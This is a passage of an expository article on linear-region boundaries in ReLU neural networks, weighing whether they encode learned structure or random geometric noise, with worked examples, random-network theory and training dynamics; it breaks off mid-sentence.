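# Linear-region boundaries in trained neural networks: learned structure or geometric noise?

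## What the boundaries are, and the two readings of them

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z, which goes through an activation function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise.

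The ReLU is the only step in the chain that is not affine (an affine function is a linear one plus a constant). For a given input, each ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by one or zero. The input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off, and while that pattern stays the same, the whole network computes one affine function. This divides input space into linear regions, which are connected parts of the space on which the network computes a single affine function. A boundary is the set of inputs at which some hidden unit's pre-activation is zero and the unit switches on or off. Much of the literature calls the regions polytopes, after the flat-sided solids of geometry, and the activation patterns spline codes.

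A network's weights determine its boundaries, and those weights start as random numbers that training then adjusts. An untrained network also has boundaries, often a great many, so an intricate arrangement of regions is not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything. Researchers disagree about how much of the arrangement comes from the data, and whether that part matters for what the network does. The debate is mostly within interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in that field want a unit for describing networks, and some have proposed the region.

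### Why later boundaries bend

The pre-activation of a unit in the first hidden layer is an affine function of the input, so the unit's boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A unit in a later layer takes the outputs of earlier units as input. Those outputs change slope wherever an earlier unit switches, so the later unit's boundary bends at those places.

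For example, a network with inputs x1 and x2 might have first-layer units ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), and a second-layer unit with the pre-activation ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1. The second-layer unit's boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 1 where only x2 is positive, the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 where both inputs are positive, and the vertical line x1 = 1 where only x1 is positive. Together these pieces form one bent line with corners at (0, 1) and (1, 0), each on the boundary of a first-layer unit.

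Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that in a fully connected network, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The result holds for all but a vanishingly small set of weights and assumes that neighbouring regions always have different affine functions. The angle of the bend depends on the weights linking the two units. If the boundaries of every pair of connected units also meet, the arrangement determines every hidden weight and bias, up to two changes that leave the network's function the same: reordering the units in a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant while dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant.

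Rolnick and Körding ran their recovery algorithm on trained and untrained networks, and it worked on both. The arrangement of the boundaries therefore encodes the weights whether or not they were learned, so successful recovery does not show that the boundaries contain learned content.

### Boundaries with no bend, and networks with no boundaries

A change of activation pattern usually changes the affine function, but not always. For example, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) equals x1 everywhere, because one unit switches on at x1 = 0 as the other switches off, and their effects cancel. Rolnick and Körding mention another case, in which an entire layer outputs zero for some inputs, so earlier units can switch there without affecting the output.

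Papers that count regions do not all define a region the same way. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) separates definitions that depend on the network's units and weights from those that depend only on the function it computes, and shows that they are not equivalent. A network can have more activation patterns than linear regions, and rewriting it to compute the same function in a different way can change the number of activation patterns without changing the number of linear regions.

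Many large networks, including language models, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. One example is GELU, which multiplies z by the probability p that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its slope rises from near zero to near one as the pre-activation goes from about −2 to 2, so a GELU unit has a transition zone where a ReLU unit has a boundary. In input space, the width of this zone is roughly 4 divided by the length of the pre-activation's gradient. A unit with large incoming weights has a narrow zone and behaves much like a ReLU. If the weights are small, the zone can be wider than the whole data set, and the idea of a boundary is no longer useful. One way to handle this, proposed by Balestriero and Baraniuk in 2018, is to give each input a probability of belonging to each region and average the regions' affine functions using those probabilities as weights. For a GELU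 unit, the average gives weight p to the output z and weight 1 − p to the output zero.

### The gradient jump

Counting regions gives every boundary equal weight, even though some bend the function sharply and others barely bend it. For a network with a single scalar output f, the size of the bend can be derived from the input gradient, the vector of f's slopes along each input coordinate.

Take an input that lies on the boundary of unit u and on no other boundary. Just to one side, u is off and contributes nothing. Just to the other side, u passes on z_u, and the later layers multiply it by some factor D_u, the output's sensitivity to u with the later units' on/off states held fixed. No other unit changes state. The affine functions on the two sides therefore differ by D_u · z_u, and when u switches on the input gradient changes by

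gradient jump = D_u · ∇z_u

where ∇z_u is the gradient of the pre-activation. On the boundary itself z_u is zero, so the output does not jump, only its slope. The jump points at right angles to the boundary, which means that the slope along the boundary is the same on both sides. And because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by it leaves the product D_u · ∇z_u alone, the jump is a property of the function and not of the way in which someone happened to write the network down.

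Consider

f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.01·ReLU(x1 − x2).

The boundaries are the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2, which cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four regions.

| Units on | f in that region | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) |
| first only | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 | (2, 2) |
| second only | 0.01x1 − 0.01x2 | (0.01, −0.01) |
| both | 2.01x1 + 1.99x2 − 2 | (2.01, 1.99) |

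Crossing the first line changes the gradient by (2, 2), a vector of length 2.83, while crossing the second changes it by (0.01, −0.01), a vector of length 0.014. The first change is 200 times larger, but counting regions or comparing activation patterns does not reveal this difference, because each crossing flips exactly one unit.

Adding 0.3 to the second unit's pre-activation shifts its boundary sideways and changes f by at most 0.003 anywhere in the plane. The same addition to the first unit's pre-activation changes f by up to 0.6.

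Small jumps are not always negligible, however. Two hundred parallel boundaries with jumps of 0.014 in the same direction bend the function as much, taken together, as the single large one. Nor does a large jump mean that the network's answer changes there. Suppose that a classifier says "yes" whenever f exceeds 1. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, is the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 on the side where the second unit is off. That line runs parallel to the first region boundary and some distance from it. It bends very slightly at (0.75, 0.75), where it crosses the second. (A classifier with several outputs has a gradient jump for each of them; for a choice between two classes, the useful one is the jump in the difference of their scores.)

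### Regions as the units of a learned description

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), by Black, Sharkey and colleagues, most of them then at Conjecture, an AI safety company, makes the main case for regions. Interpretability researchers had been describing networks in terms of single units or of directions (weighted combinations of units in a layer). But both units and directions can have several unrelated meanings. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

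A common explanation for the boundaries is superposition. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, and each feature partly activates the others. In a purely linear network this interference would reach the output, but a ReLU can block it. In an example from Black and colleagues, unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit should detect cars. If its pre-activation is, say, A + B − 1.5, then when only A is active, at strength 1, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the car unit stays off. When both are active at strength 1, it is 0.5 and the unit turns on. The car unit's boundary, A + B = 1.5, lies between one active unit and two because the task requires it. On this account, boundaries exist to keep interfering features apart, and training should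 put them where features would otherwise be confused.

The other main argument concerns scale. Doubling the activations in a layer of a linear network without biases doubles every class score, so the predicted class stays the same. In a ReLU network, the doubling can switch later units on or off, which changes the direction of the activations in later layers and therefore what they represent. A direction thus keeps its meaning only within some range. Black and colleagues propose that region boundaries mark the end of that range, which a theory of features as directions leaves unspecified. Here they mostly mean regions of a hidden layer's activation space, defined by treating that layer's activations as the input and looking at how the remaining layers divide the space.

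A large network has too many regions to describe one by one, so Black and colleagues describe it in groups of nearby regions. They argue that neighbouring regions apply similar affine functions because they differ in the state of only one unit, at least if no weights are unusually large. That condition matters because the difference between neighbours is exactly the gradient jump, which can vary widely. In the two-unit example, one neighbour differs from the starting region by 200 times as much as the other, yet Black and colleagues' measure of distance, the number of flipped units, is one for both. This measure may still be fair on average over thousands of units, but it can be badly wrong for a single boundary.

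They derived three predictions from this picture and tested them on InceptionV1 and on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They read the results as supporting two of the predictions and the third only in part. They were not sure whether the gains justify giving up directions that are valid everywhere; if networks represent things mostly linearly, regions add little.

One reader of the work objected that transformers, the architecture behind language models, rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer. A meaning that depended on scale would be fragile in such a network, so training should favour encoding meaning in directions. Sharkey accepted that this was reasonable, but answered that meaningful directions and meaningful regions can coexist. If every boundary passes through the origin, each region is an unbounded cone. Scaling an activation then never moves it out of its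 region, so each region is equivalent to a set of directions. Regions are useful only for explaining what a perfectly linear model cannot.

### Regions as geometric noise

Dmitry Vaintrob makes the opposing case in *On polytopes* (January 2025), a blog post he calls "slightly ranty" and describes as a lightly edited chat. He says that anyone who studies regions as exact mathematical objects is studying, "to leading order, a geometric form of noise".

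The argument starts from a drawing program that can only draw straight lines. To approximate y = sin(x) between 0 and π, the program picks random values of x, marks the corresponding points on the curve and joins them up. With enough points the drawing will be good, but the lengths of the straight pieces will contain almost no information about the sine function. With 19 random breakpoints there are 20 pieces, 0.16 wide on average; the widest will typically span about 0.57 and the narrowest about 0.008. Those figures would be the same for a cosine or a parabola, because they depend only on the random choice of breakpoints. Vaintrob says that real ReLU networks fitted to such curves are about this random, and that the random choice of training points adds more randomness, but the post reports no measurement of its own.

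On average, though, boundary density (the number of boundaries met per unit of distance) should follow curvature, because a network can best keep its error down by placing its breakpoints where the curve bends most. A straight piece of width h misses a smooth curve by at most about h² times the size of the curve's second derivative, divided by 8. Near the top of the sine curve, where the second derivative has size 1, a gap of 0.1 between breakpoints gives an error of about 0.001. Near x = 0.1, the same gap gives a tenth of that. This argument assumes that training can move breakpoints to where they reduce the error most. On that assumption, Vaintrob regards region statistics as a rough proxy for curvature and would prefer geometric tools that measure curvature directly.

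At least in one dimension, the gradient jump makes the contrast between single boundaries and averages exact. The slope is constant inside each region and changes only at the boundaries, so the jumps between two inputs must add up to the total change in slope. For the sine curve, the slope goes from 1 at 0 to −1 at π. The jumps in any good approximation therefore sum to about −2, however many there are, even though the position and size of each one are accidental.

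Vaintrob adds that listing the regions is hopeless. A single layer of d units, each depending on its own input coordinate, has 2^d regions, which is more than 10^30 when d = 100. This is a good reason not to try to list them all, but it isn't evidence for or against the boundaries near real data being learned.

A smooth curve is also the most favourable case for the noise reading, because it has no corner where a breakpoint has to be. The function |x − 0.3| has a corner at 0.3. A ReLU network can reproduce it exactly with two units that both switch at 0.3, and moving both switches to 0.4 leaves an error of 0.1 at the corner. The car detector above is more like this function than like the sine curve, because its task contains a threshold. The drawing program doesn't show whether the functions that real networks learn are mostly smooth curves or mostly thresholds, which is an empirical question.

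The replies to the post were mainly about tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that deals with piecewise-linear objects, which Vaintrob had dismissed as a tool for this purpose. One commenter found the dismissal overconfident. In a reply to David Holmes, a mathematics professor in the Netherlands, Vaintrob called piecewise-linear functions incidental to machine learning, because other activation functions often work better than ReLU, and whatever a shallow network can do with one reasonable activation it can usually do with another, with similar large-scale properties. A later commenter disagreed, arguing that piecewise-linear functions are simple and arise naturally as solutions of optimisation problems, so the corners may be more than an accident of the activation function. That commenter did agree with Vaintrob that a probabilistic view of them is probably important.

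Holmes suggested recording both where the function fails to be linear and how much its derivative changes across each wall (the gradient jump). Holmes had in mind the existing theory of polyhedral currents, but conceded when Vaintrob replied that ordinary currents, a more general tool, would also work.

### Four questions in place of one

The two positions are closer than their language suggests. Black and colleagues do not build on single regions but on groups of them, and Vaintrob grants that densities carry information. Both also point to Balestriero and Baraniuk's probabilistic regions as a promising refinement. What separates them is easier to test in parts:

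1. Does the arrangement differ from the random-weight baseline, that is, from the boundary statistics expected of the same architecture with untrained random weights?
2. Does the same arrangement return when the network is retrained from a different seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data?
3. Is the information in single boundaries, or only in averages such as boundary density?
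4. Does the network's behaviour depend on the arrangement?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If someone freezes a wide hidden layer at its random initial weights and trains only the output weights, the boundaries match the random-weight baseline by construction. The network's behaviour still depends heavily on them, because without them it could compute only one affine function. Conversely, training might move a boundary far from where it began, and to the same place under every seed, while its gradient jump remains too small to affect any prediction. A fair comparison between retrained networks has to use positions in input space, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary and unit 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in another.

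Every boundary with a nonzero gradient jump is a real bend in the function, which close enough querying of the network can detect. Such a boundary can still sensibly be called an artefact if the function would do its job as well with the boundary somewhere else, once the remaining weights had adjusted. By that standard, every boundary in a wide frozen layer may be an artefact, because redrawing the layer's weights at random and retraining the output weights would give a network that performs equally well. This is true even though deleting the boundaries from the finished network would ruin it.

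## Theory of random networks: the boundaries to expect without any learning

Even before training, a network can have more boundaries between classes than within a class. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) counted the boundaries in networks with random weights along straight lines between cases in a breast-tumour data set with 30 measurements per case. Lines between a malignant and a benign case crossed 70.6 boundaries on average, and lines between two malignant cases crossed 46.5. A similar gap in a trained network therefore does not by itself show that training put boundaries between the classes.

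A pattern in the boundaries is evidence of learning only to the extent that it differs from what random weights would produce. That baseline depends on the architecture, the scale of the initial weights and biases, and the location in input space. For fully connected networks, theory now predicts much of this baseline.

### Why depth does not multiply the regions

With the right weights, a ReLU network can cut a line into exponentially many pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy gives a function that rises and falls twice, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. A version of this construction by Matus Telgarsky makes 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units, or 1,024 teeth from 34 units. A network with N hidden units can have at most 2^N regions along a line.

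Networks with random weights have far fewer regions than this maximum. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little Gaussian noise to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that for networks at initialisation, the expected number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, regardless of how the units are divided among layers.

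The proof treats each unit separately. If g(x) is the weighted sum that enters a unit before it adds its bias, the unit's boundary passes through x exactly when the bias equals −g(x). The expected amount of boundary near x is therefore the probability density of the bias at that value, times the length of the gradient of g, averaged over the random weights. For one unit to contribute many boundaries along a line, g would have to cross the same level many times. That requires either very steep slopes or small swings with a bias that happens to fall among them, and a sensible initialisation makes both unlikely. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries instead of multiplying the number already there.

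Because the total boundary area is at most a constant times N per unit of volume, the mean distance from a point to the nearest boundary is at least of order 1/N. The points within a distance ε of a boundary fill a volume of at most about 2ε times the total boundary area. If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/N, this volume is less than half the space, so at least half of all points lie further than ε from any boundary.

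### Counts that hardly move in training

Hanin and Rolnick tested both results on fully connected networks before and during training on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The networks they plotted had three hidden layers, trained for 20 passes through the data and reached 95–98% test accuracy. Along infinite lines through the origin and a training image, the networks began with nearly one region per hidden unit. The count dipped slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its starting value throughout. The mean distance to the nearest boundary, measured from 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the images, stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For a network with 192 hidden units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008.

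*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a companion paper, extends the count to more dimensions. It proves that for d inputs, the expected number of activation regions (sets of inputs that share an activation pattern) per unit of volume is at most (T·N)^d / d!, where the constant T depends on the size of the gradients and the density of the biases. On planes through the origin and two MNIST images, Hanin and Rolnick's networks started with about N²/2 regions, and the number again changed little over 20 passes. It also stayed comparable to its initial value when they trained networks on corrupted or random data, a task on which extra regions should help. Because the count is much the same for real digits and for noise, it is a poor way to detect what a network has learned.

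Part of this stability is arithmetic, though. A first-layer unit has an affine pre-activation, which crosses zero exactly once on an infinite line unless the line runs parallel to its boundary. Training can slide that crossing along the line but cannot add a second. In a plane, N lines of which no two are parallel and no three meet in a point always make 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces, wherever they lie. A network with one hidden layer could therefore move every one of its boundaries and keep its count. Deeper layers do not have this constraint, so their stability is a genuine finding, but a constant total is still compatible with a large rearrangement. (In Özkan and Hirsch's experiments, training did rearrange the boundaries.)

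### From proportionality to a number

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality. Özkan and Hirsch calculate it for a network with a single input t, whose weights and biases are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The biases have variance β and the weights have variance γ. From the second layer on, each unit divides its weighted sum by the square root of the previous layer's width.

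In the first layer, a unit's pre-activation is b + wt, which is zero at t = −b/w. The ratio of two independent Gaussian variables follows a Cauchy distribution, so the position t of the unit's one boundary has probability density √(βγ) / (π(β + γt²)).

For a unit in a later layer, we hold all earlier layers fixed. Their boundaries cut the line into cells, and within each cell every earlier unit's output is an affine function of t. The later unit's pre-activation is a sum of these functions with Gaussian weights, so within the cell it has the form U + Vt, where U and V are Gaussian. We then only need to count the zeros of U + Vt in each cell.

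Over a short stretch dt, the pre-activation crosses zero only if its value at the start lies in a window of width |V|·dt beside zero. The expected number of zeros per unit of length is therefore the probability density of the value zero, times the average of |V| in the cases where the value is zero. Mathematicians call this the Kac–Rice formula. Let S be the variance of the pre-activation at t, Q the variance of its slope, and C the covariance of the two. The density at zero is then 1/√(2πS), and the average of |V| is √(2/π)·√(Q − C²/S). Their product is

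expected boundaries per unit of length = (1/π) · √(Q/S − (C/S)²)

Given the earlier layers, this is exact at any width.

S, Q and C still depend on the earlier layers, but only through averages over many units, and in a wide layer those averages settle down to fixed values. A ReLU keeps the positive half of a symmetric distribution, so it passes on half the mean square of its input. It follows that S approaches A + Bt², Q approaches B, and C approaches Bt. In the first layer A = β and B = γ; each further layer replaces A by β + γA/2 and B by γB/2. Putting these values into the formula gives, for a unit in any layer,

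ρ(t) = √(AB) / (π(A + Bt²))

which has the same Cauchy form as before. The expected number of boundaries that one such unit has between a and b is the area under this curve, (1/π)·[arctan(b√(B/A)) − arctan(a√(B/A))]. Multiplying by the number of units in each layer and adding up the layers gives the total, and the number of pieces is one more. With one hidden layer the answer is exact. With more, there is an error that grows more slowly than the number of units.

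With both variances set to 1 and an interval from −1 to 1, the first layer has A = B = 1 and the area is 1/2, so each unit has an even chance of a boundary in the interval. In the second layer, A = 1.5 and B = 0.5, so √(B/A) is 1/√3, whose arctangent is 30°, and the area is 1/3. In the third layer, A = 1.75 and B = 0.25, and the area is 0.2301. One layer of 64 units should therefore produce 32 boundaries and 33 pieces on average, and a second layer of 64 should add 21.33 boundaries. Özkan and Hirsch compared these predictions with exact counts in 500 to 2,000 simulated networks of each shape.

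| Units in each hidden layer | Predicted pieces | Simulated mean |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33 | 33.08 ± 0.09 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 ± 0.21 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 ± 0.37 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 ± 0.42 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 ± 0.36 |

For two layers of 64, the theoretical upper bound is 2^128. The last three networks all have 192 units, but their counts range from 69 to 86, so a baseline has to come from a network with the same architecture, not just the same size.

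Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, had already found essentially the same density in a different way. They started from infinitely wide networks with He initialisation, the common scheme in which the variance of a weight is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. In these networks, every unit in every layer has one boundary on average over the whole line. This agrees with the constant close to 1 that Hanin and Rolnick had measured six years earlier. Özkan and Hirsch add a derivation that starts from a finite network, because a good description of the infinite-width limit does not by itself control the number of zeros in a finite network.

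### Where the random boundaries lie

The density is highest at t = 0, and half of a layer's boundaries fall within √(A/B) of it. Hanin and Rolnick's line counts used networks whose initial biases had a variance of only one millionth and whose first-layer weights, with 784 pixels as input, had a variance of 2/784. On a line through the origin, √(A/B) is then about 0.02 for the first layer and 0.03 for the third. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the origin is a blank image and a typical digit lies about 9 away from it. Almost all the boundaries counted at initialisation were therefore close to the blank image. The distance measurements were taken around the data, so they are a better guide to the boundaries there.

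The formula also accounts for the tumour results. When the biases are small, the boundaries pass near the origin, and the expected number of boundaries that one unit places between two inputs is close to the angle between them, seen from the origin, divided by 180°. Özkan and Hirsch standardised the measurements, which puts the average case at the origin. If malignant and benign cases tend to lie on different sides of that average, the angles between the classes are larger than those between malignant cases. For their networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, the formula predicts 71.0 boundaries between the classes and 47.1 between malignant cases, corresponding to angles of about 100° and 66°. The gap reflects real structure in the data that the network has not learned.

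### From a hidden switch to a bend in the output

All these calculations count the places where a hidden unit switches, but the gradient does not jump there if D_u, the output's sensitivity to the unit, is zero. Özkan and Hirsch show that D_u is almost never zero there in a random network.

If every later layer has at least one unit on, an open path leads from the switching unit to the output. Several open paths could cancel, but D_u is a polynomial in the later weights, and with Gaussian weights a polynomial of this kind is exactly zero with probability zero. So only a later layer that is entirely off can hide the switch. Once the earlier layers are fixed, each unit in that layer is on or off with equal probability, independently of the others, so a layer of n units is entirely off with probability 2^−n. This probability is 1/16 for a layer of four units and about 5 × 10^−20 for a layer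 of 64.

At ordinary widths, one may therefore count hidden switches and bends interchangeably, at least before training. But the result concerns only whether the jump is zero, so a jump of 0.014 counts as visible just as one of 2.83 does.

### Few faces, with or without training

Regions have simple shapes even in random networks, so simple shapes alone are not evidence of learning. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, counted each region's faces, the flat sides that each lie on one unit's boundary. A region can have as many faces as the network has hidden units, and they construct networks that reach this maximum. But in random networks with three inputs and four hidden layers of 40 units, the most common regions had between 4 and 10 faces, out of a possible 160.

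Trained networks also had regions with few faces. Fan and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk, and found no region with more than 22 faces. Their informal threshold for a simple region is half the number of units, here 20, which the most complicated regions slightly exceeded. Training had made the regions a little more complicated, with more of them at 10–13 faces and fewer below 8. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, they sent random rays from 200 images of pure noise and recorded the first boundary each ray hit. They found 1,677 faces per region on average, out of a possible 26,796. This method can miss small faces, and regions around noise may not resemble regions around digits.

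A counting argument explains why regions typically have few faces. Suppose a network has d inputs and one hidden layer of N units, with N much larger than d and the boundaries in general position (no special alignments). Each boundary is cut by the others into about N^(d−1)/(d−1)! pieces, and each piece is a face of the two regions it separates. Counting each piece once for each of those regions gives about 2N^d/(d−1)! faces across all N boundaries. There are about N^d/d! regions, so each has about 2d faces on average, which is four sides for two inputs and six faces for three.

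This argument does not require random weights. With two inputs it extends to any depth, because each new cut through a region adds one region and at most four sides, so the average number of sides per region cannot rise above four. A trained network satisfies the same bound as an untrained one, whatever its task, so having few faces per region is not evidence of learning.

The theory is weaker for deep networks with more inputs. For these networks, Fan and colleagues give an average of at most 3d − 1 when all biases are zero, but their proof treats every boundary as a flat hyperplane through the origin, and boundaries in later layers bend. They also argue that training makes regions even simpler, assuming that it leaves the first layer's weight matrix with low rank (so the layer responds to only a few directions in input space). They take this assumption from other work, and the COVID-19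 network moved slightly the other way.

### What the theorems leave open

Özkan and Hirsch's formulas give only expected values, but someone with one trained network also needs to know how far a single network is likely to stray from the average. Their simulations give partial information about this spread. The ± figures in the table behave as standard errors of the mean, and for two layers of 64 units, 0.21 over 1,000 networks implies a standard deviation of about 6.6 pieces. An untrained network with 60 pieces instead of the expected 54 would be quite ordinary, so a count of 60 in a trained network is not by itself evidence of learning.

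The theorems also assume that the depth and the number of inputs stay fixed as the layers grow wider, and the size of the error at finite width is unknown. With two or more inputs, the formula gives the expected total area of the boundaries, which does not determine the number of regions. In simulations with two, three and five inputs, the measured area was within 5% of the prediction. The theory does not cover convolutional networks, because their units share weights and can switch at the same input.

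Özkan and Hirsch's theorems don't cover trained weights, which are neither independent nor Gaussian. Hanin and Rolnick's general formula can apply during training, because it allows correlated weights with any distribution that has a density. But it expresses the number of boundaries in terms of the gradients and the bias distribution, and Hanin and Rolnick point out that these are not guaranteed to stay bounded as the weights change. They expected the gradients, at least, to stay bounded in very wide networks whose weights hardly move from their initial values, though they had not checked every detail.

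## Theory of training: when the data decide where boundaries go

Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the error on the training data, and then shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. How far this moves a boundary depends on the size of the shifts relative to the weights. If the relative shifts stay small, the trained network keeps roughly the boundaries it had at its random start, but if they are large, the data largely determine where the boundaries go.

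### How an update moves a breakpoint

In a network with one hidden layer and a single input x, a unit with incoming weight w, bias b and output weight a contributes a·ReLU(wx + b) to the output. Its boundary is a single point, the breakpoint −b/w. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, write out how one step of gradient descent changes such a unit. With a squared loss, let e be the target minus the output at a training point, and let ε be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Then

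w grows by ε · a · (sum of e·x)

b grows by ε · a · (sum of e)

where both sums run only over the training points at which the unit is on. A unit that is off at every training point gets no update, so its breakpoint stays where it is.

Suppose that w = 1 and b = −0.5, so the breakpoint is 0.5, and the only training point is x = 1. The two sums are then equal, so w and b grow by the same amount. If that amount is 0.001, the breakpoint moves to 0.499/1.001, or 0.4985. If it is 0.3, the breakpoint moves to 0.2/1.3, or 0.154. A unit with w = 0.01 and b = −0.005 also starts with a breakpoint of 0.5, but an update of only 0.001 moves it to 0.004/0.011, or 0.364.

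When the input has more than one dimension, an update can rotate a boundary as well as shift it. In a deep network, a boundary also moves when earlier layers change, and D_u, the output's sensitivity to the unit, replaces a. D_u is also a factor in the gradient jump, D_u · ∇z_u. Other things being equal, training therefore updates boundaries most strongly where the function bends most, and a boundary with a negligible jump tends to stay near its random starting position.

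### Lazy training and feature learning

In lazy training, the weights move so little that the boundaries stay close to their initial positions. In feature learning, hidden units and their boundaries move substantially in response to the data. Patel and Montúfar (2025) draw this distinction in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, where lazy training fits the data with smooth functions and feature learning sometimes favours functions with only a few linear regions.

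Both regimes occur in a small example that can be solved exactly. A network with 1,000 hidden units is trained on one point, x = 1, with target 1. Every unit starts with w = s and b = −s/2, so every breakpoint starts at 0.5. Half the units start with output weight s and the other half with −s, so the initial output is zero. With a very small learning rate, training brings the output at x = 1 to exactly 1 for every value of s, but the final positions of the breakpoints vary widely with s.

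| Initial weight size s | Final breakpoint, positive output weight | Final breakpoint, negative output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4993 | 0.5007 |
| 0.1 | 0.436 | 0.569 |
| 0.01 | −0.555 | 1 |
| 0.001 | −0.945 | 1 |

When s = 1, a thousand tiny changes add up to the required output, and no unit has to move far. When s is small, the weights must grow to many times their initial size before the output reaches 1. Since w and b grow by equal amounts, they become nearly equal, and the breakpoint approaches −1 regardless of where it started. Units with negative output weights shrink their contribution until they switch off at the training point. After that they get no more updates, so their breakpoints stay exactly at that point.

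In this example the outcome depends only on the number of units times s², so ten units with s = 0.1 end up with the same breakpoints as 1,000 units with s = 0.01. A wider network is therefore lazier at a given weight size. But if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the breakpoints of a huge network move as far as those of a small one.

The learning rate matters when it is large. In the row with s = 1, one step at learning rate ε initially removes a fraction 2,250ε of the error. Above a learning rate of about 0.0009, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous error, so the errors and the updates both grow. If training recovers at all, the weights have by then moved much further than in the lazy case.

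Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step. It reduces w and b by the same factor, so it does not move a breakpoint directly. But it also reduces the output, which reintroduces error, and the gradient then corrects that error. Over long training, the two effects together can move a network from its first solution to one with smaller weights and different boundaries.

Label noise (random changes to the training targets) also keeps the weights moving after the network has fitted the data. *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) reviews a 2020 result by Blanc and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer and a direct connection from input to output. Label noise pushes these networks towards solutions whose outputs are least sensitive to the weights, and those solutions fit the data with the fewest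 possible changes of slope.

Lazy networks still learn from the data. Shevchenko and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues, and by Jin and Montúfar, in which lazy training from a uniform initialisation converges to a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the data points. The network produces this curve by slightly adjusting many gradient jumps at positions inherited from initialisation. Vaintrob's sine-curve argument fits this case well, since the exact positions of the boundaries mostly reflect the initial weights even though the function reflects the data.

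### Units that line up with the data

Maennel and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which both the initial weights and the learning rate shrink towards zero. Training then has two phases. In the first, the output stays close to zero, so the error at each training point is close to the target itself. The direction in which training pushes a unit's weights therefore depends only on which training points activate the unit and on the sign of its output weight. There are finitely many such sets of points, so the weight vectors, biases included, can settle in only finitely many directions. The loss hardly changes until the second phase, when it falls.

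Maennel and colleagues proved that, for all but a vanishingly small set of initial weights, a network with one hidden layer converges to one of finitely many functions. These functions depend on the training data and not on the number of units. For K training points on a line, they have at most 2K + 1 breakpoints. The theorem does not determine which of these functions a network converges to, so two networks with different initial weights can still end up with different boundaries.

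In one experiment, Maennel and colleagues trained networks of about 200 hidden units on five points with values alternating between 1 and 0. By the theorem, the learned function should have at most 11 breakpoints. Usually it joined the points with straight lines. When they multiplied the same initial weights by larger factors, between 0.2 and 0.8, the learned function no longer consisted of a few straight pieces.

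Another of their experiments bears directly on whether breakpoints can carry information about a task. The training points came from a W-shaped function made of five straight pieces, and the breakpoints gathered at its corners. Adding training points did not make the learned function more complicated. These results do not contradict Vaintrob's argument, which was about smooth curves.

Maennel and colleagues point out that the limit of vanishing initial weights is too extreme to describe ordinary training. For example, if all targets are positive and all inputs have length less than 1, every active unit settles in the same direction, so the network is equivalent to a single unit and generally cannot fit the data. With small but nonzero initial weights, units in other directions remain after the first phase and can grow later. On MNIST, a procedure that imitated the idealised process by adding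 one unit at a time performed nearly as well as ordinary training when there were many examples, but clearly worse when there were few.

### How much freedom the data leave

Weight decay favours networks with small weights. With one input, a unit's gradient jump at its boundary is c = a·w. Many pairs of a and w give the same jump, but (a² + w²)/2 is smallest when a and w are equal in size, and it then equals |c|. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the network with the smallest weights is therefore the one with the smallest sum of |c| over its units. Patel and Montúfar credit Savarese and colleagues (2019) with analysing this minimum for networks with one hidden layer of any width.

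The minimum often leaves the breakpoints undetermined. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so the jumps must add up to at least 2. A network can reach this minimum in several ways:

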